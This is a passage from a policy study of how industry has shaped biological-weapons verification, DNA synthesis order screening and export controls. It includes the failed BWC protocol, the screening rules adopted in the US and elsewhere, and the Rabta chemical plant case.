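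The visits were unlikely to be frequent enough to be a great burden. In January 1998 Sweden suggested 50 random visits a year worldwide, divided equally among five regional groups, so the Western countries would have shared ten. If they had declared, hypothetically, 200 sites between them, each site could have expected a visit about once in twenty years. Many non-aligned countries called equal quotas discriminatory and wanted visits allocated in proportion to the number of declared sites, which would have sent most of them to the West. Even then, American drug plants would probably have had far more visits from their own regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), than from international inspectors. PhRMA's better argument was that a company might lose something irreplaceable in a single visit.

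### Why a bacterial strain is hard to protect

A chemical company's secret is usually know-how, such as the reaction conditions at the German plant in the 1989 trial inspection, and a sample of the finished product reveals little of that know-how. In biotechnology, much of the know-how may be inside a living cell. For example, companies make human insulin by putting the human gene into a micro-organism, which produces the hormone in a tank. Tucker cited a valuation of more than $1 billion for the DNA sequences in one such organism.

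Someone who steals a few cells can grow as many as the owner has, whereas someone who steals a kilogram of an ordinary chemical still has to work out how to make more. Congress recognised this difference when it noted in a November 1999 law that losing a single strain during an inspection could cost a company billions of dollars.

PhRMA also argued that drug companies had more to lose than makers of bulk chemicals, because they spent so much on research for each product.

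The danger had some limits. A thief who had the strain would still have needed to know how to feed it and purify the product. A rival who wanted to sell the drug in a rich country would have faced patents and a regulator asking where the organism came from. The threat was therefore greatest from firms in countries with weak patent protection, and some of those countries would have been entitled to nominate inspectors.

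Inspectors can also learn a good deal without removing a living culture from the plant. They can test a sample on site for the DNA of particular dangerous microbes, get a yes or no for each, and then destroy it. Killing the cells and letting the sample leave would be riskier for the company, because a laboratory can read the DNA of dead cells too. Doing so was slow and expensive in the 1990s but is now cheap, so companies have more reason than before to worry about where their samples go.

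### The joint paper of August 2000

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which campaigned for a strong protocol, had its own working group on biological weapons. In 2000 members of that group and of PhRMA's committee on the BWC, including managers from Merck and Glaxo Wellcome, wrote down what they could agree on. Besides declarations, challenge investigations and managed access, Klotz and colleagues agreed on several points for the American law that would apply the protocol to companies:

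- The managers of a private plant, rather than government officials, would decide what inspectors could see.
- A company would help prepare any declaration about its own site, and the government could not submit it without the company's approval.
- The government would ask the industry's opinion of proposed inspectors before accepting them.
- The law would define confidential information in the way that ordinary commercial secrecy agreements do, and everybody who took part in a visit would have to sign one.

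The first point would have given drug companies more power than chemical companies have, since the chemical treaty leaves these decisions to government officials. The FAS members thought the change would fit the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. It would also have addressed a problem shown by the Pfizer visit, because companies would no longer have depended on diplomats to defend their secrets. A manager with something to hide could have misused this power, though the duty to offer inspectors an alternative would still have applied.

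FAS and PhRMA could not agree on visits that were not prompted by an accusation. FAS considered them essential, but PhRMA did not think they were worth the risk to companies' secrets and reputations, even with all the new protections. That suggests that better confidentiality rules alone would not have persuaded the industry, because they do not protect companies from bad publicity.

### The American rejection

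For the first three years of the talks, the US delegation had no approved position because the Departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce wanted weak inspections and the staff of the National Security Council wanted stronger ones. In September 1997, PhRMA complained to the council's staff that somebody had to decide. In January 1998, during a confrontation over Iraq's weapons, three cabinet secretaries settled on a compromise. The United States would oppose random visits but accept clarification visits that a host country could not refuse.

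Nobody consulted PhRMA about it. Tucker contrasted this with the chemical talks, where American diplomats had involved the chemical industry early. He warned that PhRMA's poor relations with the White House could cause the protocol to fail in the Senate.

Tóth produced a complete draft, without brackets, in March 2001. It included random visits, but gave the host two weeks' notice and let the host decide how much access to allow. On 25 July the American representative, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States would not support the draft, even with further changes. The new Bush administration argued that the protocol would not catch or deter cheats, would put military and business secrets at risk, and might weaken export controls. That December the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, which shocked its allies.

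The first two objections can both be true, even though it seems contradictory to say that visits would miss a cheat but expose trade secrets. A cheat can use the two weeks to clean up, while an honest company lets inspectors see its normal work. The protocol's supporters answered that managed access let honest companies protect their secrets too. They also complained that the draft was weak partly because American negotiators had asked for that.

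#### Could inspectors have caught anyone?

Opponents of random visits thought that violators would build secret plants rather than use declared ones. They also argued that a reasonably careful government could make weapons at a declared plant without inspectors noticing.

The history does not quite fit the first half of this argument. The Soviet Union and Iraq both hid weapons work behind civilian activity that looked legitimate. Iraq's main anthrax plant, Al Hakam, was officially an animal feed factory. UN inspectors in Iraq had much greater powers than the protocol would have allowed, and their best evidence came from paperwork showing that Iraq had imported 17 tons of bacterial growth medium it could not account for. Interviews then exposed gaps in the official story.

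But UN inspectors first visited Al Hakam in 1991, and Iraq did not admit what it was for until 1995. If it took four years with those powers, a two-day visit on the host's terms would have had little chance of exposing a well-run deception. Supporters of the protocol argued more modestly that visits would make deception harder. A government that used a vaccine plant for weapons would have to keep two sets of records, train its staff to lie and worry about every question. It might build a secret plant instead, but that would be expensive, and intelligence agencies might notice it. Visits would also give inspectors practice at ordinary plants, so they would know what looked odd during a challenge investigation.

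This case is reasonable but hard to test, since nobody can count the programmes that visits would have deterred. Opponents fairly replied that visits could give false reassurance, because a country that had passed one could cite the report against later accusations.

#### Secret biodefence work

The US military and the CIA had secrets of their own. In September 2001, six weeks after the rejection, the New York Times revealed three American projects. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could build one without being noticed. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified, in order to test the American vaccine.

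The government said all this was defensive, and it may well have been. Some arms control experts thought the bomblet, at least, came very close to breaking the treaty, which bans weapons designed to deliver germs as well as the germs themselves. The United States had not mentioned the projects in its annual exchange of information. Under the protocol, it would have had to declare its biodefence programmes and might have had to accept visits.

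Supporters of the protocol could use the same projects to argue for it. If another country had secretly copied a germ bomb, Washington would have been the first to suspect an illegal programme. More openness would have made such work look less threatening, and managed access would have let the Americans hide technical details. But that would not have reassured the officials in charge, who wanted to keep the projects themselves secret.

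#### How much the drug companies mattered

The record of 1998 suggests that PhRMA's lobbying was not the reason it got much of what it wanted in 2001. In 1998 the administration rejected random visits in a compromise that PhRMA had no part in, and accepted clarification visits that PhRMA disliked. Defence officials had enough reasons of their own to oppose the protocol. Many in the Pentagon thought the BWC was impossible to verify, and the United States objected to British plans for detailed declarations mainly because the declarations might reveal information about national defence laboratories.

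Britain had some of the world's largest drug companies and was still among the strongest supporters of random visits, so a big drug industry did not force a government to oppose the visits.

Still, the companies made rejection easier. The protocol would have needed the support of two thirds of the Senate, and senators who doubted it could cite the objections of an industry that discovers medicines. Protecting cancer research was also much easier to defend in public than protecting a copy of a Soviet bomb. If PhRMA had lobbied for the protocol, rejecting it in July 2001 would have been more awkward for the administration, but it would probably have done so anyway, just as an earlier administration had overruled the chemical industry in 1991.

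Even with American support, the protocol might have failed. Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who was in Geneva for the last stages of the talks, recalled that the members were still far from agreement on many fundamental issues.

### What industry experts proposed in 2004

The law of November 1999 required the US government to hold trial inspections at companies, universities and government sites and to analyse the results. Neither the Clinton nor the Bush administration had done so by November 2004, according to CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004). In that study, 14 people with long experience in industry designed the trials themselves. They included current and former managers from drug and biotechnology firms, two former weapons inspectors and Will Carpenter, the Monsanto executive who had led the chemical industry's work on the chemical weapons treaty.

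Carpenter acknowledged that the job would be hard. He said the chemical treaty was 10 to 100 times as difficult to monitor as the nuclear treaty, and the biological treaty was 100 to 1,000 times as difficult as the nuclear one.

The experts planned for inspectors to spend five days at a plant. They would tour the site, including its collection of microbial strains, then read documents, interview staff and check the answers against each other. They would look for anything that made no scientific, practical or financial sense, such as a factory that claimed to make animal feed but had no customers. The company could black out confidential details that had nothing to do with the treaty.

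On a routine visit to a manufacturing plant, inspectors would automatically sample only the final product. This would protect strains from theft, because most finished drugs contain none of the living organism that made them. It would not work for a vaccine made of live microbes, and it would miss anything the plant made for another purpose. The experts therefore wanted to use the trials to develop other ways of sampling. They also proposed separate trials at development laboratories, where the work changes constantly and a violation would be harder to recognise.

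They found 16 similarities between their plan and an ordinary FDA inspection. Only the size of the visiting team and perhaps the length of the visit would be more burdensome. The comparison weakens the claim that drug companies could not tolerate inspections, since the companies already tolerated very similar ones. However, FDA inspectors work for the company's own government, and a company that satisfies them gets to sell its drug, whereas it would gain nothing by satisfying BWC inspectors.

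The experts believed that skilled inspectors could tell a legitimate plant from a disguised weapons plant, but they had only planned a trial and had no results. They were volunteers who spoke for themselves. The study shows that some people who knew the industry well thought PhRMA was too pessimistic and that a trial was the way to settle the argument.

### The talks since 2022

After 2001 the treaty's members avoided serious negotiations on verification for two decades. In December 2022 they agreed to set up a Working Group to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification as one of its seven topics. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Meyer has chaired it since 2024.

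The group's draft report would create another group, open to all members, to examine possible verification measures, including legally binding ones. The current group has not tried to write a new inspection protocol, so after four years of talks the most that members can hope for on verification is an agreement to hold more talks. In August 2025 the treaty's small secretariat estimated that the new group would cost about $600,000 a year if it met for 20 days. That is modest for a disarmament meeting but about 30 percent of the treaty's annual budget.

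They have found even that difficult. The Working Group failed to finish its report in December 2025, and Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting. The group gave itself three more weeks in 2026. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The agreed text included nearly all the points that the new verification group would discuss. None of it counts, however, unless every member accepts the whole report.

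The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with a path towards verification still under discussion. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the delegates to reach consensus that week.

### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) saw a real change of tone from a country that had long resisted verification, and urged diplomats to use it before it faded.

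It seems to have faded quickly. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a longtime observer of the treaty's meetings, records that the White House published no plan and that the United States submitted no working paper to the December session. American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December instead. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual information forms, flag worrying research and watch supply chains. He mentioned verification in his final paragraph, without connecting it to AI. In August 2026 the American delegation was questioning the words "legally-binding" in the draft report.

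Experts disagree about how useful AI would be for checking compliance with the treaty, but Fluegel found none who thought it could do the job alone. It might be good at the kind of work that exposed Iraq's biological weapons program, such as comparing import records with what a plant claims to produce. But somebody would have to supply the records, and a competitor could learn a great deal about what a drug company is making from what it buys and how much. A government that wanted AI to check such records would therefore face the old argument about trade secrets again.

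For now, drug companies have no draft inspection rules to support or oppose. The disputes in Geneva are between governments, over matters such as sanctions, export denials and who may pay into a trust fund. In NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), two specialists call on campaign groups, scientists, universities and "other key stakeholders", presumably including companies, to help the negotiators. The clearest guides to what American drug companies would accept are still PhRMA's white paper and its joint paper with FAS, both more than 25 years old. The companies' products and methods have changed a great deal since then, and their views may have too. Practice visits, which some delegations suggested in August 2025 could help the new verification group, would be one way to find out what companies would accept now.

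## Gene synthesis companies and the screening of orders

A biologist who needs a particular gene can order it online from a gene synthesis company. She enters the gene's sequence as a string of letters, and the company builds the DNA from chemicals and posts it to her laboratory. Most customers are drug companies, universities and contract research firms, which use the DNA for ordinary work such as developing vaccines, diagnostic tests and industrial microbes. Some manufacturers also sell benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

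The same service could help someone make a weapon. In 2002 three scientists at Stony Brook, New York, reported making live poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, without using any natural virus. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, said the work was meant as a warning that terrorists wouldn't need to obtain the natural virus. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) write in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that the result was not very surprising scientifically but changed the policy debate.

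A gene synthesis company sees what a customer wants before the material exists, whereas a weapons inspector arrives after a plant has been running for years. Researchers therefore regard the order stage as the main point at which someone can stop misuse, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). But no treaty requires screening at that stage. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, since its protocol failed, and *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* confirms that no binding global standard requires every supplier to check its orders. Companies began screening orders largely on their own initiative.

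### How a company checks an order

When a customer opens an account, the company checks who they are and whether they belong to an organisation with a plausible use for DNA. When an order arrives, software compares the sequence with those of dangerous microbes and toxins, mostly taken from government control lists. If the closest match is a "sequence of concern", an employee examines the order. *Screening State of Play* found this general pattern in 18 interviews with suppliers and other people in the field.

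Suppose a university team is developing a test for a regulated virus and orders part of one of its genes. The software flags the order, and a reviewer asks what the project is and checks whether the laboratory can handle the material safely and, if it is abroad, whether the sale needs an export licence. If the answers make sense, the company ships the DNA. Otherwise it refuses the order and may report the customer to the authorities, usually the FBI in the United States. A flat ban on such sequences would be simpler, but it would also stop people from developing vaccines and tests for the diseases that matter most.

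Screening raises the familiar problem of trade secrets, but here the secrets belong to the customers, since an order can reveal what a drug company is working on. For this reason, an early screening program called Blackwatch avoided sending orders to an outside database. SecureDNA, a free system launched at MIT in 2019, encrypts both the order and the list of dangerous sequences before comparing them. This keeps the customer's design private during the check, much as managed access protects a chemical plant's secrets during an inspection. It also prevents anyone from reading the list to find dangerous sequences to make.

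### How the companies wrote the rule

Blue Heron Biotech, an American firm founded in 1999, was one of the first to screen orders, and it tried out Blackwatch after the anthrax letters of 2001. In December 2004, Congress gave other suppliers a reason to pay attention by making the unauthorised synthesis of smallpox virus a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law defined the virus so loosely that it arguably also covered the related virus used in smallpox vaccine. Suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices to this crime.

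In June 2006 a Guardian reporter, using an invented company name, had a small fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. The reporter had taken scientific advice to keep the risk low, but the story embarrassed the industry. That summer Blue Heron and six other firms formed a consortium to agree on common practices. They also intended to lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong, and did not consider the 2004 law sensible. The consortium worked out with the FBI how companies should report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

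Chemical manufacturers had gone to Geneva twenty years earlier for much the same reason, but governments there were already drafting a treaty. The gene synthesis companies had to write the screening rule themselves, and they disagreed about how much to spend on screening.

A German-led association drew up a code of conduct under which human experts would examine worrying matches. Experts were expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. In the summer of 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, proposed an automatic check against a preset list instead. This check was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and Nature called the dispute a "standards war". Critics objected that many firms already did stricter screening, and by September the two companies had withdrawn the proposal. On 19 November GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript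 and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose common protocol required human review.

Under the IGSC's protocol, members had to screen every sequence and every customer, keep records for eight years, and refuse and report orders where necessary. No law required any of this. Two big companies gave up a cheaper method within a few months, which suggests that the norm already had some influence. The companies may also have been thinking about the government, which had been working on its own guidance since 2007.

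The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its draft *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* in 2009, eight days after the IGSC announced its protocol. Officials chose voluntary guidance because they could update it as the science changed, and because it did not require a new regulator. The IGSC said the draft was largely consistent with its protocol. HHS issued the final version in October 2010, and some people in the industry thought it set a lower standard than companies already followed.

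HHS turned down several requests that would have made screening easier or stricter. It rejected a list of approved customers because suppliers would have had to share their customer lists. It also declined to provide a database of dangerous sequences beyond those of regulated organisms, because scientists could not yet reliably tell from a sequence whether it was harmful. The guidance mainly covered organisms that the law already restricted. This made some sense, because controlling the DNA of a microbe that anyone could legally obtain would have been odd.

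The IGSC updated its protocol in 2017, 2020 and 2024. HHS (2023) extended the guidance to RNA and shorter pieces of DNA, and to resellers, makers of benchtop machines and the laboratories that use the products. HHS also wanted screening to eventually cover every sequence, from any organism, known to contribute to disease or toxicity, but acknowledged that a full database of such sequences might not exist.

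### A price difference of 50 pence

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order to verify that a customer is legitimate, and describes cost as a major barrier to wider screening.

Two hypothetical firms each fill 100,000 orders a year, charging £50 per order and spending £47 to make and deliver it. Firm A also spends 95p per order on screening, so its profit is £2.05 per order instead of £3. Firm B does not screen, so it can cut its price to £49.50 and still earn £2.50 per order, more than A earns at £50. If A matches the cut, its profit falls to £1.55 per order. B's customers may also get their DNA sooner, because B does not ask them questions about their orders.

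An honest customer gets nothing extra from firm A for the additional 50p. If A's screening prevents an attack, everybody benefits, including firm B and its customers. Screening gives A some protection against lawsuits and a ruined reputation, but an attack using any company's DNA would probably hurt the whole industry. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) described the result in the real market, where some companies, in the United States and elsewhere, skip screening to save money and gain an advantage over those that pay for it.

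As DNA gets cheaper, screening takes up a larger share of the price of an order. The 95p screening cost is about 2 percent of a £50 order but nearly 10 percent of a £10 one, and an expert's time does not get cheaper along with the DNA. Employing a specialist also costs small firms more per order. A specialist who costs £60,000 a year adds 60p per order at a firm with 100,000 orders a year, and £12 at a firm with 5,000.

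A law that required both A and B to screen would remove B's cost advantage, and customers would pay at most about a pound more for a gene. This helps to explain why companies that already screen have asked for regulation. Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks, two large American firms, have endorsed bills to require screening. They may well care about biological weapons too.

### Conditions on American research money

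The US government first tied screening to federal research funding through a policy on AI. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that also covered synthetic DNA, because of concern that AI could help people design dangerous organisms. The order led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to write the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). From April 2025, researchers with federal life sciences funding were to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework.

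Suppliers attested to their own compliance in notices such as Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*. Biden's order had told two government agencies to develop technical standards and tests, but neither had finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an order giving officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticised Trump's order for creating uncertainty about rules that were just taking effect.

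The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The main change is that suppliers can no longer simply declare that they comply, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will decide which sequences count as dangerous and test both the screening services and the suppliers. HHS will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Approved suppliers must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. Benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

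The penalties fall mainly on the buyer. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control what their scientists buy. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

It does not cover laboratories that receive no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that these laboratories do 25 percent of American research on human pathogens.

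A funding condition gives Firm B a financial reason to screen only some of its orders. Suppose 40,000 of its 100,000 orders come from federally funded laboratories. Those orders bring in £100,000 in profit and would cost £38,000 to screen, so B would be foolish to give them up. Screening the other 60,000 would cost another £57,000 and bring in no extra business. NTI points out that the policy does not require suppliers to screen private customers, although some may find it easier to treat all customers alike. A supplier with only private customers has even less reason to pay for screening.

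Congress could close this gap. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, which Mehta and Hopkins call the first bipartisan bill to require private-sector screening. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had become law by late 2026, and NTI wants Congress to pass a combined version early in its next term. In June, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

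Mehta and Hopkins warn that big suppliers can afford to comply more easily than small ones and might use the rules to protect their market position. Donald Rumsfeld made the same complaint about chemical companies in 1997. Free screening software and outside screening services reduce the burden on small suppliers, but someone still has to call the customer and understand the answer.

### Rules in other countries

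Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024, with no equivalent of the American funding condition. The European Commission proposed a much stricter law, the EU Biotech Act, in December 2025. Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU would have to screen orders, national authorities would audit suppliers, and violators could be fined up to 5 percent of their annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027. New Zealand's government also proposed mandatory screening, but its bill stalled over provisions on genetically modified organisms.

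China has no national screening rule, though its largest suppliers, including BGI, have joined the IGSC and say they follow its protocol. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it.

In most countries, a careless supplier faces a real legal threat only from export law. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains that governments penalise suppliers only if they find that dangerous sequences went abroad without the right licence. A domestic sale may carry no such risk.

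The rules are at least similar. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compared the international standard, the British guidance, the IGSC's latest protocol and the 2024 American framework. All four call for identity checks on every customer and closer checks on anyone who orders a sequence of concern. A supplier that sells in several countries can therefore meet most of the requirements with one system.

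### How many companies screen, and how well

The evidence on how widely suppliers screen orders is patchy. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genomics centre, found that suppliers widely followed the voluntary guidance. According to Mehta and Hopkins, major suppliers commonly screened orders by 2024, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Neither source gives the share of the world's orders that is screened.

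Practical tests have been less reassuring. In one that Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT made public in 2024, 36 of 38 companies filled test orders that should have raised questions. A company that filled an order may still have screened it, since its staff may have flagged the sequence and then accepted the customer as legitimate. That is a fair defence of an individual company, but a poor defence of the system if nearly all of them misjudged the customer. The result suggests that the number of companies with a screening policy is a poor measure of how well they screen.

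According to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent will correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Advocates describe these goals as victory, which implies that the industry is still some way from them. Even if the industry met them, up to a fifth of suppliers might not screen at all.

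Publishing the names of companies that fail independent tests would show would-be attackers where to place orders, a problem that chemical inspections mostly lack. Sentinel Bio therefore wants disclosures to leave some uncertainty about which suppliers might let an order through. The public then has to take much of the evidence on trust. Confidential testing by NIST would be a reasonable compromise, provided that NIST can remove suppliers that fail. But the policy makes NIST's work "subject to the availability of funding". According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of Science magazine's reporting, Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money will arrive in time, but still considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

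Some biologists think the debate exaggerates the danger of DNA orders. Turning DNA into a working pathogen takes practical skills that are hard to learn from a paper, and there are other ways to obtain a pathogen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness. But if skill is a real barrier, screening can be useful without stopping everyone, because an inexperienced attacker may need several attempts, and each new order is another chance for someone to notice. Esvelt criticizes several parts of the American policy but still expects it to make misuse harder.

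#### Buying from someone else

A customer refused by one company can try another. The founders of the IGSC wanted a common protocol partly to prevent this, but it binds only members. Mehta and Hopkins argue that American rules could prevent much of the switching that the protocol does not, because American buyers make 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases and foreign suppliers want their business. They think such rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

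This estimate seems optimistic for the policy as it stands. It assumes that a foreign company that screens orders from American customers will screen everyone else's too, but it may be cheaper to screen only where required. A law covering the whole American market would give suppliers more reason to use one system for everybody. The EU's proposal would too, since few large suppliers would want to give up both markets.

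Companies could also warn each other about customers they have refused. They have good reason to hesitate, since customers expect confidentiality and a mistaken warning could harm an innocent researcher. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* therefore argues for a legal safe harbor for companies that share such information. In 2004, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearinghouse to investigate suspicious orders across suppliers. The new American policy creates part of one by sending flagged orders to federal authorities, but it doesn't cover suppliers without federally funded customers. Mistrust between the United States and China also makes a shared international system unlikely.

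## Export controls and the companies they depend on

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods, software or knowledge abroad. Gene synthesis companies need one to export some dangerous sequences, as do firms that sell reactor parts, certain chemicals, precise machine tools and many other products. Export controls can stop a country from getting these products, while inspectors can only look for what it already has. But the officials who issue licences rarely meet the buyer, so they depend on the exporter to tell them about the sale.

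### How a licence works

Suppose a trading company in Dubai orders 200 vacuum pumps from a German manufacturer and says they are for a milk powder factory. The manufacturer compares the pumps with a control list, which describes goods by technical features such as material, size and precision. If the pumps match an entry, it applies for a licence and attaches an end-user statement, in which the buyer promises to use the goods for a stated purpose. Officials compare the application with what they know about the buyer, sometimes with help from intelligence services, then approve or refuse it. Customs officers can check the shipment against the papers when it leaves.

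The pumps may fall just short of the list's specifications, perhaps because the buyer chose them to avoid the controls. Most industrial countries therefore also have a catch-all rule, which lets the government stop exports of unlisted goods that might be intended for a weapons programme. In the EU, an exporter that knows unlisted goods are intended for such a programme has to tell the authorities.

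The pump maker's sales engineer may know more about a sale than the licensing official, who sees only a form giving the pump's use as "milk powder". The buyer may, for example, have asked for seals that resist a corrosive gas no dairy would use, turned down free installation and refused to say where the factory was.

Real buyers have made similar slips. *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (Zanders and Remacle, 1991) reports that in late 1975 Iraq apparently asked an American firm, Pfaudler, to build a pesticide plant. They signed a preliminary agreement, but the deal fell through because the Iraqis did not want to start with a pilot plant, the normal first step for a company new to pesticides. Iraq then approached the British firm ICI and eventually signed with an Italian company.

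The size of an order can also be a clue. A West German trader, Alfred Hempel's Rohstoff Einfuhr, usually bought a ton or two of heavy water a year from Norway. (Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and such reactors are useful for making plutonium.) In 1983 it bought more than 15 tons and promised in its end-user statement that the use would be peaceful. The Wisconsin Project's *Germany's Heavy Water Laundry* (2017) describes the purchase as part of a series of diversions. The seller knew the customer's usual order and could have asked why this one was so much larger.

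A government's intelligence services may have a list of front companies, while the exporter sees only a polite customer with a plausible story. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) in Washington found that companies often cannot detect illegal buyers on their own. The firm and the government therefore need to share what they know to get a full picture of the sale.

In the late 1980s, West Germany's licensing office could do little talking with exporters. About 80 people had to review some 80,000 applications a year, or four or five each per working day, and few of them had the technical knowledge to judge them. West German exporters also sent about 18 million consignments abroad each year, and the office never saw an application for most of them.

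### Imhausen and the plant at Rabta

In 1984 Imhausen-Chemie, a West German chemical firm, accepted a $150 million contract from Libya to build a plant, supposedly for pharmaceuticals and insecticides. The firm's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, later admitted in court that he had soon realised the plant was for nerve gas, according to TIME's *West Germany The Wages of Death*. He went ahead anyway, set up a dummy company in Hong Kong and made $12 million in profit.

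The firm sent components to Hong Kong first, to hide that they were going to Rabta, south of Tripoli. It also shipped through Belgium, which had almost no controls on goods in transit. Inside the company, staff called the project "Pharma 150". The chief chemist, Eugen Lang, knew what the plant was for by 1986, as JTA's *Executive Admits He Knew in 1986 Firm Helped Libya with Poison Gas* reported. At his trial he produced a cheque for 225,000 marks, about $130,000, and said it was his bonus from Rabta, which he was giving away.

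The West German government had received warnings for years, but some of them were wrong. Its intelligence service reported in 1980 that Libya wanted to make its own chemical weapons. In 1983 it reported a plant at Abu Kammash, and it stood by that report until withdrawing it in October 1988. Zanders suggests that this mistake made Bonn more hesitant about Rabta, but admits that this is speculation.

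In November 1984 the West German government told the licensing office to send it any application to export chemical plant equipment to Libya. This measure could only catch firms that applied, and JTA's *West German Court Won't Free Man Said to Have Aided Libya* reports that the judges found Hippenstiel-Imhausen had shipped sensitive equipment without applying for the necessary papers. An intelligence briefing in June 1987 named Rabta and predicted that the plant would soon make one to three tons of sarin a day.

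American diplomats pressed Bonn privately from August 1988, got little response, and leaked the story to the press around the new year. On 5 January 1989, Chancellor Helmut Kohl complained to President Reagan about an "escalating campaign" and a lack of legal evidence. Bonn at first denied that West Germans were involved. Evidence kept accumulating, and police arrested Hippenstiel-Imhausen in May. He pleaded guilty in June 1990 and received five years in prison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*, three colleagues were sentenced the following year, including Lang, who received 16 months.

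The prosecutors could charge Hippenstiel-Imhausen only with breaking export rules and evading income tax. Ricke (2012), a former German customs investigator, notes in *Der Aufstieg Pakistans zur Atommacht und der Beitrag deutscher Unternehmen* that even a very serious export offence carried at most three years in prison, so the tax charge presumably accounts for part of Hippenstiel-Imhausen's five-year sentence. The maximum fine was 500,000 marks, roughly $290,000 at the rate used for Lang's cheque, or about 2 percent of the firm's profit from Rabta.

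#### The new German law

The government proposed much tougher rules in February 1989. According to Joachim Badelt, who followed the legislation for the Brussels volume, industry associations said they understood the need for change but objected to most of the specifics. At a parliamentary hearing in October, they opposed longer sentences and a clause that made it a crime to help a chemical weapons programme through recklessness. They argued that companies would be at a disadvantage against foreign competitors if they had to investigate what their exports were really for.

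Members of the governing parties took up many of these objections and cut the minimum sentence from two years to one, a term that judges could suspend. In May 1990 several American senators wrote to the president of the West German parliament to ask for a quick vote. The opposition then used its majority in the upper house to restore the tougher sentence. The law took effect in November 1990, nearly two years after Kohl had promised it.

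The new law kept the recklessness clause and allowed Germans to be prosecuted for helping to make chemical weapons abroad. The licensing office grew from 70 people in 1989 to 170 by the end of 1990. According to exportcontrols.info, German rules also required each exporting company to name a senior executive who was personally accountable for the firm's illegal exports. That accountability gives the executive a strong reason to question the sales department closely.

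The reforms came too late to stop the plant at Rabta. By March 1990 American intelligence believed the plant had made up to 30 tons of mustard agent. German intelligence gave the same figure but doubted that Libya could make nerve agent there. It said the Libyans had used makeshift methods that badly corroded equipment not designed for the job.

### Khan's suppliers

The most important thing Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, obtained in Europe was knowledge of centrifuge designs, and he did not need an export licence to take it. From 1972 he worked in Amsterdam for a contractor to Urenco, the uranium enrichment company. He was cleared only for less sensitive papers about the Dutch centrifuge, but his employer asked him to translate highly secret documents, including some about two advanced German designs. He could often take documents home. In December 1975 he flew to Pakistan,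 supposedly on holiday, and did not come back.

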